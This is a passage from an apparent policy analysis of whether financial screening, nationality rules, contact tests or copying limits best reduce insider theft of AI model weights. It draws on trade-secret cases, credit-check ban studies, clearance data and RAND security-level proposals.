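Tokyo Electron's subsidiary stood to win more orders if its etching machines suited the new process. The judge concluded that Chen Li-ming mainly wanted to "improve his personal work performance", according to WOKV. The published accounts do not mention payments to the three engineers or debts owed by any of the four men. The engineers' motives are less clear than Chen's, though he evidently relied on old friendships.

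In April 2026 a court sentenced Chen Li-ming to ten years in prison, Chen Wei-chieh to six, Wu to three and Ko to two. It also fined the subsidiary NT$150 million (about $4.8 million), the Taipei Times reported. Tokyo Electron had said after the first indictments that it had found no evidence that the technology had reached third parties. According to the Hong Kong China News Agency (2026), Taiwan's Supreme Court rejected the last two appeals on 30 July, and Wu and Ko had not appealed.

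Employees cannot copy model weights with a phone camera, but they can photograph a password or an encryption key, and a former colleague can ask them for either. Financial checks on Chen Li-ming would not have helped TSMC, because he no longer worked there.

Taiwanese prosecutors are investigating another former TSMC employee, Lo Wei-jen, whom the company accuses of taking secrets to Intel. He was a senior executive, so if the accusation is true, low pay probably doesn't explain it.

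### Careers, businesses and sales

Carnegie Mellon University has collected insider cases for many years. In *The CERT Guide to Insider Threats* (2012), its researchers Cappelli, Moore and Trzeciak reported that few people who steal intellectual property plan to sell it. Most want it for a new job, a business of their own or a foreign organisation. Some take work they helped create and feel they own, while others recruit colleagues to get material they could not reach alone. Financial hardship was more typical of insiders who committed fraud, who often held junior, non-technical jobs.

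Li's alleged conduct would fit the pattern of an employee who takes his own work to a new job, and Chen Li-ming's resembles that of an organiser who draws in others. Cappelli and colleagues also found that many thefts happen within about a month of resignation. Li allegedly copied files three days before he resigned. Ding began copying files 19 months before his own resignation, so a company that watched only people who had handed in their notice would have missed nearly everything he took.

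Very high pay has not prevented this kind of theft. Anthony Levandowski, an engineer in Google's self-driving project, received a $120 million bonus. He took confidential files when he left in 2016, and Uber agreed to buy his start-up for $680 million in shares, but the deal never paid out, according to Fortune (2020). A judge sentenced him to 18 months in prison and called the theft the biggest trade-secret crime he had ever seen, the U.S. Department of Justice reported. President Trump pardoned him in January 2021.

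Levandowski also went bankrupt, but only after Google had won back the bonus and more in a legal dispute over his departure. A researcher who counted bankruptcies among convicted thieves without checking the dates would wrongly record him as financially distressed at the time of the theft. Thompson's comparison of spies with their colleagues may have the same problem.

Peter Williams, a general manager at a US defence contractor, sold components of hacking tools to a Russian broker. The US Department of Justice announced in 2026 that he would serve 87 months in prison and forfeit $1.3 million, cryptocurrency, a house, watches and jewellery. Prosecutors described a man enriching himself, which fits greed better than financial need. His case is the closest of these to a sale of model weights, since the buyer wanted a working tool it could use immediately.

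Sales of stolen files may be more common than the known cases suggest, because theft to advance a career is easier to detect. Someone who steals for that reason has to join a competitor, raise money or show customers what they can do. Ding's public pitch exposed him. An employer would have far less to notice if an engineer sold weights to an intelligence service and stayed in the same job.

The record is also weak evidence against a link between debt and theft. Six people have been convicted in these AI and chip cases: Ding, Levandowski and the four men in the TSMC case. None of the accounts mentions financial distress before the theft. If the accounts were complete and 47.5% of such thieves had financial problems, as Thompson found among spies, the chance that none of the six had them would be about 2%. At 28.4%, the rate Oppler and colleagues found among employees who committed financial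 misconduct, the chance would be about 13%.

But reporters and judges often have no reason to discuss someone's credit record. If they mention existing financial problems only a third of the time, the chance that none of the six published accounts would include any rises to about 36%, even at Thompson's rate. The four men in the TSMC case also knew one another, so they are not four independent cases. The cases document ambition, competing employers and opportunities abroad, but they provide almost no evidence for or against a role for debt.

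### Whether high pay prevents distress

Li's share sale and the much larger sales at OpenAI suggest that many long-serving researchers could easily pay off ordinary debts. They are weaker evidence about a typical employee's finances. If 200 of the roughly 600 sellers at OpenAI had reached the $30 million limit, they would account for $6 billion of the $6.6 billion total, and the other 400 would have received an average of $1.5 million. Employees who had joined recently or held few shares may have received nothing.

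Shares in a private company are also hard to turn into cash. Staff can usually sell only when the company arranges it, so someone can be worth millions on paper and still struggle to pay the deposit on a house. A stock market listing may not help immediately, because newly listed companies usually stop staff from selling for several months. If Anthropic did this when it listed in November 2026, employees who were counting on their shares may still be waiting to sell them.

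Employees can go into debt to pay tax on shares they have not sold. When an employee uses stock options to buy shares for much less than they are worth, the US alternative minimum tax can apply to the difference. On a paper gain of $2 million, at the top rate of 28%, the bill could reach $560,000, and it may be due the following spring. If the employee borrows the money to pay it and the share price then collapses, they still owe the lender. A credit report would probably show a bank loan, but it would not show an unpaid tax bill.

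Gambling losses can exceed any salary, and wealthier gamblers can borrow more. Divorce and family obligations are probably more common causes of financial trouble. An engineer may support parents in another country or have guaranteed a relative's business loan there, and a US credit report would normally list neither. These obligations deserve particular attention at AI companies because so many of their technical staff come from abroad. They are also a reason to be cautious about using credit reports, which can look cleanest when they contain the least information about a person.

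Well-paid staff can also lose their jobs, as when Meta cut about 600 jobs in its AI division in October 2025. A laid-off researcher with a large mortgage may have been counting on several more years of share awards, and one on an H-1B work visa usually has no more than 60 days to find another employer or leave the United States. Either might be very open to an offer, even with no overdue debts.

Default and bankruptcy are probably rare among senior lab staff, although no lab seems to have published figures. Financial strain may not be rare, because it depends on what people have promised to pay as well as on what they earn. Wealth changes what a recruiter would have to offer. Someone who had sold $7 million of shares would care little about a few thousand dollars for a report, the usual price in the online recruitment cases, but might care a great deal about funding for a start-up.

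### Contractors, support staff and technicians

The argument that high pay makes staff harder to recruit barely applies to the people who label data, answer support tickets, maintain servers or clean server rooms. Many work for outside firms and own no shares in the lab. Their jobs can also be insecure. xAI, for example, laid off about 500 data annotators in September 2025. Most annotators have no access to model weights, but some contractors have more access than their pay or status would suggest.

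At Ding's trial, his lawyers said that more than 160,000 Google employees and contractors could open many of the documents he had copied, according to Bloomberg Law's *Ex-Google Worker Guilty of Stealing AI Tech for Chinese Firm* (2026). The lawyers had an interest in making the secrets look badly guarded, and the jury convicted him anyway. Even if the number is right, it counts people who could open documents, and far fewer could have copied weights. Still, it shows how quickly access can spread beyond the staff a security team knows.

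The contractors who gained access to the model in the Mythos Preview incident of April 2026, described earlier, worked for outside firms, so checks on Anthropic's own staff would not have covered them. Nothing in the reporting suggests that anyone paid them or that they needed money. Curiosity would explain their actions just as well.

Weights themselves have leaked through an outside organisation. In January 2024 Arthur Mensch, chief executive of the French company Mistral, said that an "over-enthusiastic employee" of an early customer had leaked a compressed version of one of Mistral's older models, which the company had shared with the customer. Mensch's description suggests a motive that a credit check would not detect.

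Money is more likely to matter to workers like the Coinbase support agents, for whom a modest bribe could exceed a year's pay. An AI company that checked everyone's finances would therefore tend to flag its lower-paid workers. Suppose 500 people have weight access: 300 well-paid researchers and engineers, of whom 3% have serious financial problems, and 200 technicians and contractors, of whom 19% do, about the rate among the federal employees Oppler and colleagues studied. The split and the 3% are invented. The check would flag nine researchers and engineers and 38 technicians and contractors, so about four-fifths of those flagged would be in the lower-paid group. Yet Ding, Levandowski and the TSMC engineers were all skilled professionals, and a check for unpaid bills might have cleared all of them.

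## What financial screening costs

If an AI company takes weight access away from people with bad credit records, most of those affected will be honest, as the calculation for 500 staff showed. They may lose pay or promotions, and the company loses their work. The best evidence on how credit checks affect people comes from ordinary jobs, because several American states have banned most employers from using the checks and economists have studied the results.

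### Whether a credit record predicts how someone works

Credit bureaus sell reports to employers as evidence of character, prudence and the risk of fraud, but research gives this limited support. *No More Credit Score*, a Cato Institute brief by Clifford and Shoag, mentions earlier work suggesting that credit scores are unrelated to job performance. This doesn't contradict the weak link with financial misconduct that Oppler and colleagues found, because performance and honesty are different.

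Old bankruptcies seem to reveal especially little. US credit reports show a Chapter 13 bankruptcy, in which the person repays part of the debt under a court plan, for seven years, and a Chapter 7 bankruptcy for ten. In *Bad Credit, No Problem?*, Dobbie, Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues (2019) used this difference to study the effect of removing the record. They compared Chapter 13 filers, before and after the seven-year point, with Chapter 7 filers whose bankruptcies were still visible. The Chapter 13 filers could borrow much more after the record was removed, but their employment and earnings hardly changed.

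Dobbie and colleagues also found that hidden bankruptcies still predicted trouble with credit but did not predict how people fared in the labour market, after controlling for a few basic facts about each person. The study did not measure theft or other misconduct, and it concerns old bankruptcies, whose removal raises a credit score by only about 10 to 15 points, according to Ballance, Clifford and Shoag in the full paper behind the Cato brief. More recent marks may matter more to employers. When Swedish credit bureaus removed pawnshop borrowers' default notices after three years, more of them found work. A company that insists on checking credit would lose little by ignoring bankruptcies more than seven years old.

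### What happened when states banned the checks

*Who Benefits from Bans on Employer Credit Checks?* (Friedberg, Hynes and Pattison, 2021) studied the people the bans were meant to help. It used a US government survey that followed households from 2008 to 2013, recorded who was working each week, and asked whether the household had recently failed to meet essential expenses. Failing to meet these expenses is a good proxy for a poor credit record, since in another survey 57% of people who found it very difficult to pay their bills had subprime credit scores, compared with 19% of everyone else.

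Ten states introduced bans during the period, and unemployed people there with money trouble began finding jobs at a rate 28% higher than similar people elsewhere. Friedberg and colleagues put the gain at about seven weeks less unemployment and $3,700 more in earnings. Seven weeks may be slightly too high, because if the chance of finding a job is the same every week, a 28% higher rate shortens the average 26-week search by a little under six weeks. The improvement began only after the bans took effect, and only for people seeking jobs that the bans covered, so it is less likely to be a coincidence.

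People with money trouble who found work under the bans also kept their jobs longer. If credit reports had been protecting employers from bad hires, more of these workers should have left or been dismissed early. However, the survey had little information about employers and could not detect a worker who stayed for years but stole from the employer.

Ballance and colleagues found a similar gain in neighbourhoods with an average credit score below 620, where employment rose by roughly 3.7% to 7.5%. Employment fell in neighbourhoods with averages between 630 and 650, so the bans may have moved some jobs from people with mediocre credit to people with bad credit. Employers also began to require a degree or previous experience in more of their adverts in low-score areas, according to data from 74 million online job adverts.

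Less encouragingly, *The Unintended Consequences of Employer Credit Check Bans for Labor Markets* (Cortés, Glover and Tasci, 2019) found that after the bans, job postings fell by 5.5% in affected occupations, compared with exempt occupations in the same county and the same occupations nationwide. Fewer postings do not necessarily mean fewer jobs, and Friedberg and colleagues found no significant change in total employment.

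The bans appear to have hurt Black job-seekers, although many supporters expected the bans to help them. Bartik and Nelson (2025) estimate in *Deleting a Signal* that the bans lowered the rate at which Black job-seekers found work by three percentage points and raised the rate of involuntary job loss among newly hired Black workers by four. Ballance and colleagues also found that unemployment among Black adults of prime working age rose by one percentage point relative to white adults.

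Bartik and Nelson's explanation is that employers misjudge Black applicants more often when they rely on interviews and similar methods. They estimate that the standard deviation of the random error in these methods is about 60% larger for Black applicants. A credit report therefore adds more to what an employer knows about Black applicants, even if their credit is worse on average.

In a simplified example, suppose that ability has a standard deviation of 1 among both white and Black applicants. The interview has an error of 1 for white applicants and 1.6 for Black applicants, and a credit report has an error of 1 for both. If the errors are independent, an employer can detect a share k / (1 + k) of the variation in ability, where k is the sum of 1 / error² over the methods used.

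| What the employer uses | White applicants | Black applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Interview only | 50% | 28% |
| Interview and credit report | 67% | 58% |

Without the credit report, the employer does 17 percentage points worse with white applicants and 30 points worse with Black applicants. An employer who hires only applicants who seem well above average would then overlook more of the strong Black candidates. The assumption that a credit report reveals as much about ability as an interview is generous, and the difference would be smaller if the report revealed less.

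The gains for people in financial trouble and the losses for Black job-seekers can both be real, because the two groups only partly overlap. Friedberg and colleagues had too few Black job-seekers in the states with bans to test for those losses. Their estimate moved closer to Bartik and Nelson's when they restricted their data to match that study's.

These studies show that dropping credit checks isn't automatically fairer. If managers judge reliability by their own impressions instead, some of the people the company wanted to protect may do worse. The studies can't show what screening would do at an AI company, because the bans usually exempt jobs as sensitive as those with weight access.

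### Unequal credit records and EEOC v. Kaplan

In Friedberg and colleagues' survey, unemployed people in financial trouble had earned less in their previous jobs than other unemployed people, and were more likely to be Black, Hispanic or female. A rule against hiring people with poor credit will therefore exclude some groups more often than others, even if nobody intends it to, a problem known as disparate impact.

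Under Title VII, the main US law against discrimination at work, an employer can defend such a rule by showing that it is related to the job and necessary for the business. The person suing can still win by identifying an equally effective alternative that excludes fewer people. The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces the law, said in a 2010 letter that a credit check that disproportionately excluded Black and Hispanic candidates would be unlawful unless the employer could show that it was needed.

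The EEOC sued Kaplan, an education company, for checking the credit of applicants for jobs with access to students' financial information, and lost in a federal appeals court in 2014. Kaplan had not recorded applicants' race, so the EEOC's expert had a team guess it from driving-licence photographs. The courts rejected this method as unreliable, leaving the agency without statistical evidence of a racial disparity. The appeals court also noted that the EEOC ran credit checks on applicants for most of its own jobs.

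The judges never had to decide whether Kaplan's credit check was necessary or whether it predicted theft, although the ruling is sometimes taken as approval of such checks. In April 2025 President Trump ordered federal agencies to give disparate-impact cases less priority. This lowers the legal risk, but employees can still sue.

An AI company may be unable to tell from its own figures whether a check has a disparate impact. Suppose 25 of its 500 people with weight access are Black, and the check flags five of them (20%) but only 10% of everyone else. Even if the underlying rate were 10% for both groups, five or more of the 25 would be flagged about one time in ten. Although the check flags Black staff twice as often, it would also pass a long-standing rule of thumb, which treats a difference as suspicious when one group's pass rate is less than four-fifths of another's. The pass rates here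 are 80% and 90%, a ratio of 0.89.

The company may find it harder to explain why it did not use a less intrusive alternative. If it could reduce the risk as much by revoking weight access for people who do not need it, a court might reasonably ask why it looked at anyone's debts.

### Disparities in clearance decisions

Finances are the leading reason for refusing clearances to defence contractors, but clearance records can't show whether there are racial disparities because the process does not collect data on race. *Assessing the Potential for Racial Bias in the Security Clearance Process* (Piquado, Beaghley and colleagues, 2022), a RAND report, identified finances, drugs and criminal records as areas in which wider inequalities could affect decisions. A later RAND report, *A Diverse and Trusted Workforce* (Beaghley, Paige and colleagues, 2023), recommended that applicants be able to volunteer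 demographic details for separate analysis. According to ClearanceJobs' *Report Asks Questions About Bias in the Clearance Process* (2023), the later report also singled out the clearance form's financial questions, because racial wage gaps may leave minority applicants with more problems to report. Neither RAND report measured whether bias occurs.

PERSEREC, the defence research centre that built the spy database, filled in the missing data by linking clearance files to personnel files, which record race. *An Examination of Racial, Ethnic, and Gender Disparities* (Lo, Ciani and colleagues, 2023) covered nearly 977,000 people who worked for the US Navy and Marine Corps between 2017 and 2019. Of those with a clearance decision in the period, 1.3% of Black personnel and 1.4% of white personnel received a statement of reasons. In both groups, 0.5% lost or failed to obtain a clearance. Lo and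 colleagues concluded there was no firm evidence of racial or gender disparities.

The results vary surprisingly little between groups. About 43% of Black, white, Asian and Hispanic personnel had a clearance decision during the period, as did 43% of service members and 43% of civilians and contractors. Security incidents were equally common (2.6%) among service members and everyone else with access, and outcomes barely varied with age. Young sailors and middle-aged contractors would probably not have such similar records. An error in linking the two sets of files could produce this pattern by scattering the bad outcomes at random. Nothing in the study confirms such an error, but anyone repeating the study should check for one first.

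Lo and colleagues offer two explanations. The process may be standardised enough to prevent bias, or the rules may discourage people with debts or drug offences from applying. In the second case, the decisions could look fair because much of the inequality would arise before anyone applies. The study did not separate refusals by guideline, so it cannot show whether the financial rules affect one group more than another.

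A wider study by PERSEREC (2024) used fiscal 2022 data from across the Defense Department, including 437,162 people undergoing clearance decisions. It found that race and gender had weak but statistically significant relationships with several outcomes, including how long decisions took and who received a statement of reasons. In a group that large, even a tiny difference can be statistically significant. The data on waiting times may be especially unreliable, because GAO, the congressional auditor, found that 86% of the timeliness figures it analysed were inaccurate. If the files were linked correctly, the evidence so far makes a large racial gap in final clearance decisions unlikely, but it does not rule out smaller gaps or an effect on who applies.

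### What the law allows in California and New York

Most leading US labs have their headquarters in California, where several laws apply to credit checks. The federal Fair Credit Reporting Act does not limit the checks to particular jobs, but it requires an employer to tell the person in a separate document and get written permission before buying a report. Before refusing a job or taking other adverse action because of the report, the employer must give the person a copy of it and a summary of their rights, so that they can point out mistakes.

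California's Labor Code section 1024.5 goes further and bars employers from using credit reports for most jobs. One exception covers jobs with access to trade secrets or other confidential information that is valuable because it is secret, provided the company makes reasonable efforts to protect it. Model weights fit that description well. The exception depends on the job, so a lab could not use it to check every employee. The lab must also tell the person in writing which exception it is relying on.

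New York introduced a similar ban on 18 April 2026 (Morgan Lewis, *New York State to Prohibit Employers’ Use of Consumer Credit Information*, 2026). Ten other states already had one (Bahrenburg, *New York Employers Beware Credit Checks Are Being Banned Statewide*). The New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2025) exempts non-clerical jobs with regular access to trade secrets, jobs that require a security clearance, and jobs whose regular duties allow the employee to modify the systems that keep intruders out of a network. These exemptions would probably cover researchers who work with weights and administrators who control access to them.

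Cleaners and maintenance crews may be able to reach the machines that hold the weights, but it is doubtful that this counts as regular access to trade secrets. An employer might therefore be free to check the credit of a wealthy researcher, whose report is likely to be clean, but have no clear right to check that of a low-paid worker in the same building.

New York's ban also covers information about missed payments, debts in collection and bankruptcies that an employer gets directly from the individual, so replacing a credit report with a questionnaire would not avoid it. California's section 1024.5 applies only to credit reports. New York's law may also protect New York residents who apply for jobs in other states, according to Mondaq's *New York Is the Eleventh State to Restrict Employers Use of Credit*.

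The EU and Britain restrict financial checks on employees through data-protection law rather than a general ban. An employer needs a lawful basis for a check and must be able to show that it is necessary and proportionate for the job. Consent is usually a poor basis, because an employee who fears losing their job is not free to refuse.

### The dispute over disclosure

California's Investigative Consumer Reporting Agencies Act (ICRAA) applies when an employer pays an outside firm to look into someone's character, reputation or way of life. The employer's main duties, according to Just Security's *Vetting Foreign AI Talent* (2026), are to tell the person in writing what the inquiry will cover, get their written permission, and let them ask for a copy of the findings.

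Tom Lyons of the 2430 Group, a non-profit that works against economic espionage, told a Senate committee that these rules can prevent companies from checking for foreign influence. He said a counterintelligence assessment was "not something that should be shared with the employment candidate". His concern is reasonable, because a report might reveal that investigators know about a particular front company or contact, and a planted candidate could pass that on.

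The objection is much weaker for financial checks. People generally know what they owe, so a foreign intelligence service would gain almost nothing from employees seeing their own credit reports. ICRAA also waives its notice and consent duties when an employer seeks a report because it suspects the person of misconduct, so a company does not have to alert an employee it already suspects.

Disclosure also catches mistakes. Credit bureaus can confuse two people with similar names or list a debt already paid. Even in the government's system, lawyers rejected about 9% of draft statements of reasons as inaccurate. Piquado and colleagues found that clearance applicants may not understand what investigators have collected about them, and recommended encouraging them to request their files.

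Just Security suggests that the government could keep the sensitive intelligence and give a lab only a recommendation about access. It also raises the possibility of Congress overriding the relevant parts of ICRAA for a narrow set of AI jobs. Either change would protect sources, but an employee might lose access without learning why. The contractor in case 25-00082 at least received a list of allegations she could answer. A lab that relied on secret recommendations could give its staff less protection than the Pentagon gives people who handle classified information.

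### Nationality as the rival test

A government worried about weight theft could also restrict access by nationality, as the United States briefly did. On 12 June 2026 the Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed a licence to export its Claude Mythos 5 and Fable 5 models or release them to any foreign person, even one inside the United States. Under US export rules, "foreign person" excludes permanent residents and refugees. Anthropic could not screen users by nationality, so it suspended access to both models worldwide, including for its own foreign staff. The department lifted the controls on 30 June after negotiations, but it could impose similar controls on other models.

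A nationality rule could exclude many of the people who build the models. Just Security cites an estimate that, in July 2023, about 70% of leading AI researchers in the United States were foreign-born or foreign-educated. Many of them are now citizens or permanent residents, so an export rule would affect a smaller share, which labs do not publish.

A trait that so many people share cannot be very useful for identifying insiders. Suppose 200 of 500 people with weight access are foreign nationals. Removing all 200 would lose the company 40% of its authorised staff. Even if every future insider were among them, this would prevent only two and a half times as many expected compromises as removing 200 people at random. At Thompson's rates, a credit check did almost five times as well as chance for each person removed.

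The spy cases cannot show whether foreign nationals are a greater risk. Nearly everyone in them is American, which is expected because US clearances are normally limited to citizens. The TSMC engineers passed secrets to a former colleague in their own country, so a rule based on nationality would probably not have stopped them.

Employers who restrict access by nationality also face legal risks. US law bars discrimination by national origin. In most cases, it also bars employers from preferring citizens to refugees or recent permanent residents, unless another law requires it. The Defense Department ran checks every two years on naturalised citizens who had enlisted through a programme for immigrants with needed skills, but did not check other citizens in the same way. In *Tiwari v. Mattis*, a federal court found that this discriminated by national origin and that the department had not justified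 it. The case concerned a government employer, but it shows that national security does not excuse every such policy.

Just Security recommends judging people by their contacts and conduct instead. Its proposal is based on a US arms-export rule that lets companies screen foreign staff for "substantive contacts" with certain countries, such as regular travel, business ties or continuing contact with their agents. In Linwei Ding's case, this would have been more relevant than a credit check, because he was negotiating with Chinese start-ups while he copied Google's files.

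The contacts test is less neutral than it sounds. Continuing contact with a country's nationals also counts under the rule, and an engineer who telephones her parents in China every week has such contact. If reviewers treat ordinary family ties as suspicious, the test becomes, in effect, a nationality test. Just Security also presents no comparison showing that people with such contacts are more likely to steal. Undeclared work for a competitor or an unexplained copy of a sensitive file is better evidence, because it concerns something the person did.

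### Whether screening makes people hide their debts

Punishing employees for owing money gives them a reason to hide their debts and gives blackmailers something to threaten them with, as the cases of Thomas Cavanagh and indebted Taiwanese soldiers suggest. It is unclear how often this happens, and no study seems to have measured whether employees hide debts or avoid financial advice because their employer checks credit. The closest evidence comes from other kinds of screening. *An Evaluation of the Utility of Expanding Psychological Screening* (Baweja, McGrath and colleagues, 2019), a study for the Defense Department based on existing research and interviews with nine experts, concluded that applicants were likely to misrepresent themselves on psychological tests and that more screening could hurt morale and recruitment. It advised limiting any expansion to the highest-risk groups.

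A credit report is harder to falsify than a questionnaire because its information comes from lenders. But somebody who knows that the employer reads credit reports can borrow from relatives, a foreign bank or an unlicensed lender instead. The employer would then see a clean record, while the employee owed money to someone who might be harder to deal with than a bank. It is plausible that screening leads some employees to borrow this way, but the ban studies did not test it.

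Credit checks might also encourage people to pay their bills. *Consequences of Employer Credit Check Bans*, an earlier version of the study by Cortés and colleagues, found that borrowers with poor credit fell behind on more payments after the bans. They may have had less reason to protect their credit records once employers stopped checking, or the bans may have damaged the job market and left them with less money. The second explanation is hard to reconcile with Friedberg and colleagues' finding that people in financial trouble found work faster after the bans, so the incentive may be real. That would favour credit checks, though the incentive helps only people who have the money to pay.

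Without waiting for a theft, an AI company could test whether credit checks discourage staff from seeking financial help. It could pay an outside service to give staff confidential financial advice, then introduce the checks at one office several months before another. The service would report only the total number of people who used it at each office. If use fell at the first office after the checks began but held steady at the second, that would suggest the checks were discouraging people.

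## Personnel security for staff with weight access

*Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI*, a RAND study by Mitch, Malone and colleagues (2025), says that some AI companies have reportedly begun vetting staff to prevent theft of their intellectual property, but that few details were public at the time. This makes it hard for outsiders to tell which companies look at employees' finances, or what happens to an engineer found to be in debt.

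### What companies have said

The Frontier Model Forum's *Issue Brief* on security is probably the best public account of shared practice. The Forum is an industry body, and its director, Meserole, told Congress that its members are Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. The Forum based the brief on member companies' publications and on discussions with their security experts.

The Forum recommends giving each person the least access their job requires, dividing sensitive tasks between teams, and requiring at least two administrators for critical operations. To address insider risk, it also recommends accurate records of who has which permissions, software that detects unusual behaviour, and training that helps colleagues hold one another to account. The brief does not include background or credit checks, but members may still use them, since the Forum describes its recommendations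 as only a starting point.

In the 2025 proposal *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, Nevo, lead author of RAND's report on model weights, criticised two companies' security commitments. Google DeepMind planned to reach only SL2, which does not cover insiders, for models that could substantially increase someone's ability to cause mass casualties. OpenAI had committed to no concrete security measures even for models that would make biological or chemical terrorism significantly more likely. These criticisms apply to the companies' commitments at the time, and their actual security may have been stronger. Security staff from Anthropic and OpenAI have since contributed to the draft SL5 standard, although Thiergart and colleagues note that contributors do not necessarily endorse all of it.

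### What outsiders propose

At RAND's security level 3 (SL3), a company has an insider-threat programme and a way for staff to report security risks, and it tells employees that it monitors how they use the weights. At SL4, it also tests employees' integrity from time to time. For example, it could stage an offer from a fake recruiter to see whether staff report it.

The SL5 draft of March 2026 goes much further. Under it, a company gives every job one of five sensitivity levels, from ordinary corporate access to custody of the weights. Everyone completes a "Private SF-86", modelled on the form for US clearance applicants. The company repeats the screening every 18 months at the lowest level and every 13 months at the highest. From the third level up, staff must report foreign contacts and accept limits on second jobs. At the top two levels, the company also interviews employees and their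 references. Weight custodians, at the highest level, accept restrictions on what they do after leaving and must always have another authorised person with them in the most sensitive areas.

The rule on second jobs fits cases such as James Fondren's. Requiring the disclosure form from every employee is harder to justify. The government version includes questions about debts, and New York's new ban covers information about missed payments that employers get from employees. A company there would probably have to remove those questions for staff with no access to trade secrets. Thiergart and colleagues have not settled how to screen non-US citizens to an equivalent standard, or how much monitoring is feasible in states with strict privacy laws. They also question whether private vetting can be enough for SL5 without government help.

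Just Security proposes matching the depth of vetting to the harm a person could do. Most employees would need only a check of their immigration status and of government watch lists. People who query unreleased models or test them for dangerous capabilities would also undergo a review of their foreign contacts. Only the few who could move raw weights or disable a model's safeguards would be vetted under an adapted version of SEAD 4, the US clearance guidelines, which would cover financial vulnerability among other things. The proposal is unusually explicit about money, but a company that adopted it would still have to decide whether to keep the government's rule that any doubt counts against the applicant.

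The government could do some of the vetting itself. Mitch and colleagues describe three forms this could take.

| Government help | Who could use it | What the company would learn | Main limitation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full security clearance | US citizens | Whether the person is eligible | Excludes foreign staff |
| Tailored investigation without a clearance | Possibly foreign nationals too | Findings about risk | Needs new legal authority |
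| Name check against security databases | People the company submits | Pass or fail | Finds only people already on file |

Chemical plants once used name checks of this kind, which identified at least ten people with suspected links to terrorism. Of the three checks, only the full clearance would clearly cover an employee's debts. The other two could look for ties to foreign intelligence services, which a company can do little to check itself. Those ties matter more than debt if a candidate has been planted.

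The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) requires defence, energy and intelligence officials to develop partnerships with willing AI companies within 120 days, or by early October 2026. Under these partnerships, the government may help companies by "assisting with personnel vetting", but it does not have to. The memorandum does not specify which staff officials would check, which records they would use or who would see the results.

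Nevo proposes that two federal agencies, one for cybersecurity and one for background investigations, design a screening process for AI staff that does not slow hiring too much. This might require exceptions to employment law, for which Nevo cites the nuclear industry as a precedent. US nuclear plants must already evaluate a person's credit history before granting unescorted access.

### Four measures compared

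A company could run a credit check when it hires someone, monitor credit continuously afterwards, invite staff to disclose money trouble in return for confidential help, or limit what any one person can copy. These measures address different routes to compromise.

| Measure | Route it addresses | Evidence | What it reveals about staff | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Credit check at hiring | Recruits and volunteers already in debt | Debt is linked to misconduct, but no study shows how well it predicts compromise | Several years of borrowing and missed payments | Most known insiders turned after joining |
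| Continuous credit monitoring | Debt that develops after hiring | Same link; wide government use does not prove that it works | New missed payments throughout employment | A recruiter can move faster than lenders report |
| Voluntary disclosure with help | Need, and blackmail over debt | Indirect evidence that relieving money pressure could help | Whatever the person chooses to disclose | Someone planning a theft stays silent |
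| Limits on copying | All routes, including greed and coercion | Calculations and security tests; experts disagree about output limits | Records of work activity | Staff may collude, or find a less protected copy |

A credit check at hiring is less useful when US lenders have little information about the applicant. An engineer who moved to the United States last year may have almost no credit record there, however much they owe in their home country. The company can make the check less intrusive by asking the screening firm to report only serious defaults, so that nobody at the company sees ordinary loans.

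Continuous monitoring by a company would be much narrower than the government's version. *The Personnel Vetting Process*, by Walsh, Beaghley and colleagues, lists seven kinds of information the government checks: terrorism, foreign travel, suspicious financial activity, criminal activity, credit, public records and information specific to each agency. A company can buy credit reports and search public records, but US banks must keep their reports of suspicious transactions confidential. The company might therefore learn that an engineer had missed a mortgage payment, but not that a stranger had started sending them money.

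Suppose 2% of 500 people with weight access fall seriously behind on a debt each year. Monitoring would produce ten alerts a year, nearly all about honest people. With so few alerts, the company could offer each person proper help, which is a better reason for monitoring than the hope of catching a spy.

Voluntary disclosure could reveal financial trouble sooner, because employees usually know they are short of money before a lender reports it. They also know about debts that no US lender will report. The study of financial advisers found that housing losses led to more misconduct among those who had difficulty borrowing. This suggests that access to an affordable loan might reduce the pressure to break rules, although the study did not test a loan scheme.

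Limits on copying model weights can work without anyone knowing staff members' motives. Suppose that 20 people can copy the weights, and each has a 1 in 1,000 chance of becoming compromised over five years. The chance that at least one will be compromised in that time is about 2%. If every copy needs approval from two of them, and people become compromised independently, the chance that at least two will be compromised is about 1 in 5,300.

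Assuming that the two people would be compromised independently probably understates the risk. Chen Li-ming persuaded several former colleagues to help him take TSMC's secrets, and one of them used an unsuspecting colleague's password. If a compromised employee had a 5% chance of persuading or tricking a second person into approving a copy, the risk would be about 1 in 1,000, which is still only a twentieth of the risk without the two-person rule.

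The SL5 draft also physically limits how fast data can leave the isolated systems that hold the weights. Thiergart and colleagues don't specify the speed, but at one megabit per second, for example, a one-terabyte model would take about 93 days to transfer. The connection could still carry roughly 20,000 words of text a second. But larger legitimate transfers would have to travel on encrypted disks, which might make it impractical to train one model across several sites.

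Some of RAND's experts considered limits on output extremely useful and easy to reconcile with normal work, while others thought they would be ineffective and seriously harm legitimate use. Mitch and colleagues point out that existing security standards do not cover these limits and recommend pilot programmes. They also describe software that slows the flow of data when it detects an attempt to take weights, giving the security team time to respond.

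A company can test these limits without waiting for a real theft. RAND recommends that testers try to take the weights out, and Nevo wants government teams to run such tests with insiders' login details. If the testers succeed, the company knows what to fix. It has no comparable way to test whether a credit check would identify someone who would later steal the weights.

### Support that staff might use

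Support only helps people in trouble if they are willing to ask for it. After Taiwanese prosecutors charged the reserve captain who had looked for a loan online, the Taipei Times proposed in an editorial that the military offer interest-free loans and well-paid overtime to service members in hardship. The loans would compete with the moneylenders who recruit soldiers for China.

The editorial cites no evaluation of such loans, and another of its proposals could undermine them. It calls for strict penalties for soldiers who use illegal lenders, so a soldier who already owed money to one would risk punishment by asking for help. The military could instead let soldiers refinance these debts without penalty if they identify the lender. To find out whether the loans work, it could introduce them at some bases a year before others, then compare missed payments, use of illegal lenders and reports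 of suspicious offers, since spying itself would be too rare to compare.

**Hardship loans.** An AI company could pay an outside lender to run a similar scheme, so that managers don't learn who has borrowed. The lender should pay creditors directly, especially when gambling caused the debt. Repayment should not become due immediately if the borrower leaves, because that would create a crisis just as they lose their income. The cost would be small. If ten people a year borrowed $20,000 each and a fifth of the money was never repaid, the company would lose $40,000 a year. However, US tax law can treat the interest saved on an employee loan of more than $10,000 as pay, and listed companies generally cannot make personal loans to their executives.

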